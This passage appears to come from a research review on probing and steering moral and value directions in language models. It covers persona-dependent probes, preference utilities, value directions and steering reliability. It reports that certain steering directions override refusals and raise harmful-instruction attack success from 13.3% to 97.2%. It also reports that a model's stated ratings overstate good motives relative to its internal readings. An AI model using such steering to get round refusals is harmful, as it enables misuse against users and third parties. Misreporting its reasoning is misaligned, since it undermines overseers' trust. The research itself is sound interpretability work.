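The specific part $d$ made up only 5% to 8% of the squared length, so the cosine was between 0.84 and 0.90. The shared part resembled the effect of an instruction to apply some unnamed ethical theory. Vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone, built in the same way, had a smaller shared part and did make the answers differ. Comparing each ethical vector only with random ones would not have revealed the problem.

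Contrasting the theories with each other, instead of contrasting each with a neutral instruction, cancels $s$. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) did this with sentences that varied the style of reasoning and the verdict separately. In three models, it found one direction that separates rule-based from consequence-based reasoning and a perpendicular one that separates approval from disapproval. Steering along the reasoning direction also changed the models' behaviour. However, the sentences came from existing benchmarks. In *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026) found that probes for five ethical frameworks depended partly on the surface features of benchmark templates. A direction for moral theory could therefore partly reflect how each benchmark phrases its items.

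### Whose attitude the score reflects

A model can also use a direction to produce someone else's verdict. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) trained morality probes on ordinary acts, such as telling a supervisor, truthfully or falsely, that you are sick. They then told Llama 3.1 8B to respond as a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican and applied the probes to 300 statements about disputed subjects, including abortion and gun ownership.

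Accuracy on ordinary acts was about 99% with no role and stayed high in both roles. On the disputed subjects, the readings depended heavily on the role. Across three kinds of probe, the median probability of "acceptable" for acts that conservatives would be expected to endorse was 3% to 21% in the liberal role and 67% to 97% in the conservative one. The readings for acts associated with liberals moved the other way. Adding a constant vector to every activation would have moved the readings for both kinds of act in the same direction, so a changed mean can't explain these opposite shifts.

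The roles also changed how the directions for different concepts aligned. The cosine between the liberal–conservative and good–bad directions was 0.39 in the liberal role and −0.47 in the conservative role. The differences between roles correlated at 0.84 on average between pairs of eight models, so they are probably not artifacts of outlier dimensions, which might distort such cosines in one model.

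Most moral probes are trained on texts labelled with human judgments. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) used the model's own choices instead. They offered Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B pairs of tasks and recorded which task each model chose to do. From these choices they calculated a utility for each task, a number for how much the model favours it. A linear probe on activations then predicted the utilities of new tasks, with correlations of 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen.

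To find out whether the probe followed preferences or just the content of tasks, the researchers gave Gemma an "evil" persona. The probe scored harmful tasks 4.52 lower than harmless ones on the same subjects when Gemma was in its default role, and 1.15 higher when it was in the evil role. With a probe trained on a separate text encoder, which represents the content of the conversation, the difference only went from −3.23 to −1.01, so the text alone explains some of the change but not the reversal. In another test, the evil persona's utilities had a correlation of −0.15 with the default assistant's, but the assistant's probe still predicted them with a weak positive correlation of 0.24.

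Steering in Gemma gave a much stronger result. Adding the direction to one task's tokens and subtracting it from the other's moved the chance of choosing the first task between about 1% and 99%, depending on the strength and sign. The direction tracks the preferences of whichever persona is active, and it also steered choices in the other personas. This is good evidence that Gemma uses the direction to choose. However, the choices are between tasks, and the direction also separates true statements from false ones, so it may represent something broader than moral approval.

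Asking for a value in the prompt adds a further complication. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) built two directions for each of ten basic values. They built the "intrinsic" direction from answers to ordinary user questions with no special instruction, and the "prompted" direction from answers to the same kind of question with an instruction to hold the value. Each direction was the difference in means between answers that expressed the value and answers that didn't.

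The intrinsic and prompted directions overlapped, and both could steer Qwen2.5-7B. On a six-point questionnaire, intrinsic directions raised the target value by an average of 1.74 points and prompted ones by 2.21. After the researchers removed the overlap, the effects fell to 0.47 and 1.62. Much of what remained of the prompted directions had little to do with values. The difference between prompted and intrinsic directions was similar for all ten values, and steering along the average difference made models obey harmful instructions. In Llama-3.1-8B, it raised the success rate of one set of attacks from 13.3% to 97.2%.

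A direction built from instructions can measure obedience along with the value. Intrinsic directions, which are built without such instructions, avoid this problem but don't necessarily represent the model's own values. A question about a career is likely to produce an answer about achievement, so the two groups of answers used to build the direction may differ in what users asked as well as in the value expressed.

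### Internal readings and reported ratings

Comparing a projection score with what the model writes requires a common scale. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, made one for the motives that Gemma 4 12B attributes to a doctor who reports a colleague's fraud. For each motive, they trained a probe on 70 everyday events that existed in four versions, each stating a different motive. They put the probe's score and the model's own rating on a scale set by those texts:

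$$r = \frac{s - s_0}{s_1 - s_0}$$

Here $s_1$ is the average for texts that state the motive, and $s_0$ is the average for texts that state its opposite. This gives the scale a usable zero and removes the effect of activation size. The table shows the results when the doctor reported the fraud inside the clinic.

| Motive | Internal reading | Model's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | 0.69 | 1.18 |
| Concern for others | 0.05 | 0.79 |
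| Self-interest | −0.11 | −0.15 |
| Intent to harm | 0.10 | −0.02 |

Wu and Shi conclude that the model's reports exaggerate good motives, while its low ratings for bad motives match what it represents internally. The evidence against hidden malice is fairly good. The internal reading rose to between 0.90 and 1.01 when the scenario stated that the doctor wanted to harm the colleague, so the probe could detect that motive.

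The claim about exaggeration is weaker because the probes may miss information that the model uses. In one check, the researchers added a sentence saying the two doctors were rivals for a position. The model's rating of self-interest rose by 0.50, but the internal reading rose by only 0.03, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.32. Something in the activations must have raised the rating, but the probe barely detected it. Similarly, a low internal reading for concern for others might mean that the model represents that motive along another direction.

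These readings concern motives the model attributes to someone else. A model could represent a whistleblower as acting from duty and still have no stable attitude of its own toward whistleblowing.

### When causal tests mislead

A change in verdict after steering may come from a side effect. Wu and Shi added the direction for intent to harm until the model's rating of that motive matched the human average. Its rating of self-interest also rose almost to the human level, and its rating of concern for others, already too high, rose further. Gilg and colleagues found that their preference direction could also override refusals of harmful requests. Yu and colleagues report that steering along moral foundations changes moral behaviour, but each direction may also change other things.

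Steering also fails on many individual texts, even when it works on average. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) studied this in Llama 2-7B-Chat with 36 sets of two-choice questions about behaviour and personality. For each question, Braun subtracted the activation for the answer that lacked the behaviour from the activation for the answer that showed it, then averaged 250 of these differences to get the steering vector. Steering was more reliable when the individual differences pointed the same way and when the two kinds of answer were well separated along the vector.

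Suppose the differences all have length one and the average cosine between pairs of them is $\bar c$. If there are many differences, their average cosine with the steering vector is about $\sqrt{\bar c}$. When $\bar c$ is 0.64, this is 0.8, and the vector represents most differences well. When $\bar c$ is 0.04, it is only 0.2, and the vector may describe hardly any of them. An average effect can hide this disagreement. If steering raises the verdict score by 2 for 60 texts and lowers it by 1 for 40, the average still rises by 0.8. Researchers should therefore check the cosines of the individual differences before steering and report the share of texts that moved the wrong way, as Braun does.

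Even reliable steering doesn't identify a unique direction. Braun built steering vectors for the same behaviours from seven kinds of prompt. The vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well. Gilg and colleagues likewise found several perpendicular probes that tracked preferences on tasks like those used in training. If a model's approval of an act depends on many directions, a score along one of them may miss changes along the others.

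Failed interventions, such as Cho and colleagues' attempt to remove their moral direction, are hard to interpret for the same reason. Gilg and colleagues' probe predicted choices better in Qwen than in Gemma, but none of the steering methods they tried had a comparable effect in Qwen. Qwen may not use the probe's direction to choose, or may use it in a way that adding a vector at one layer can't reproduce.
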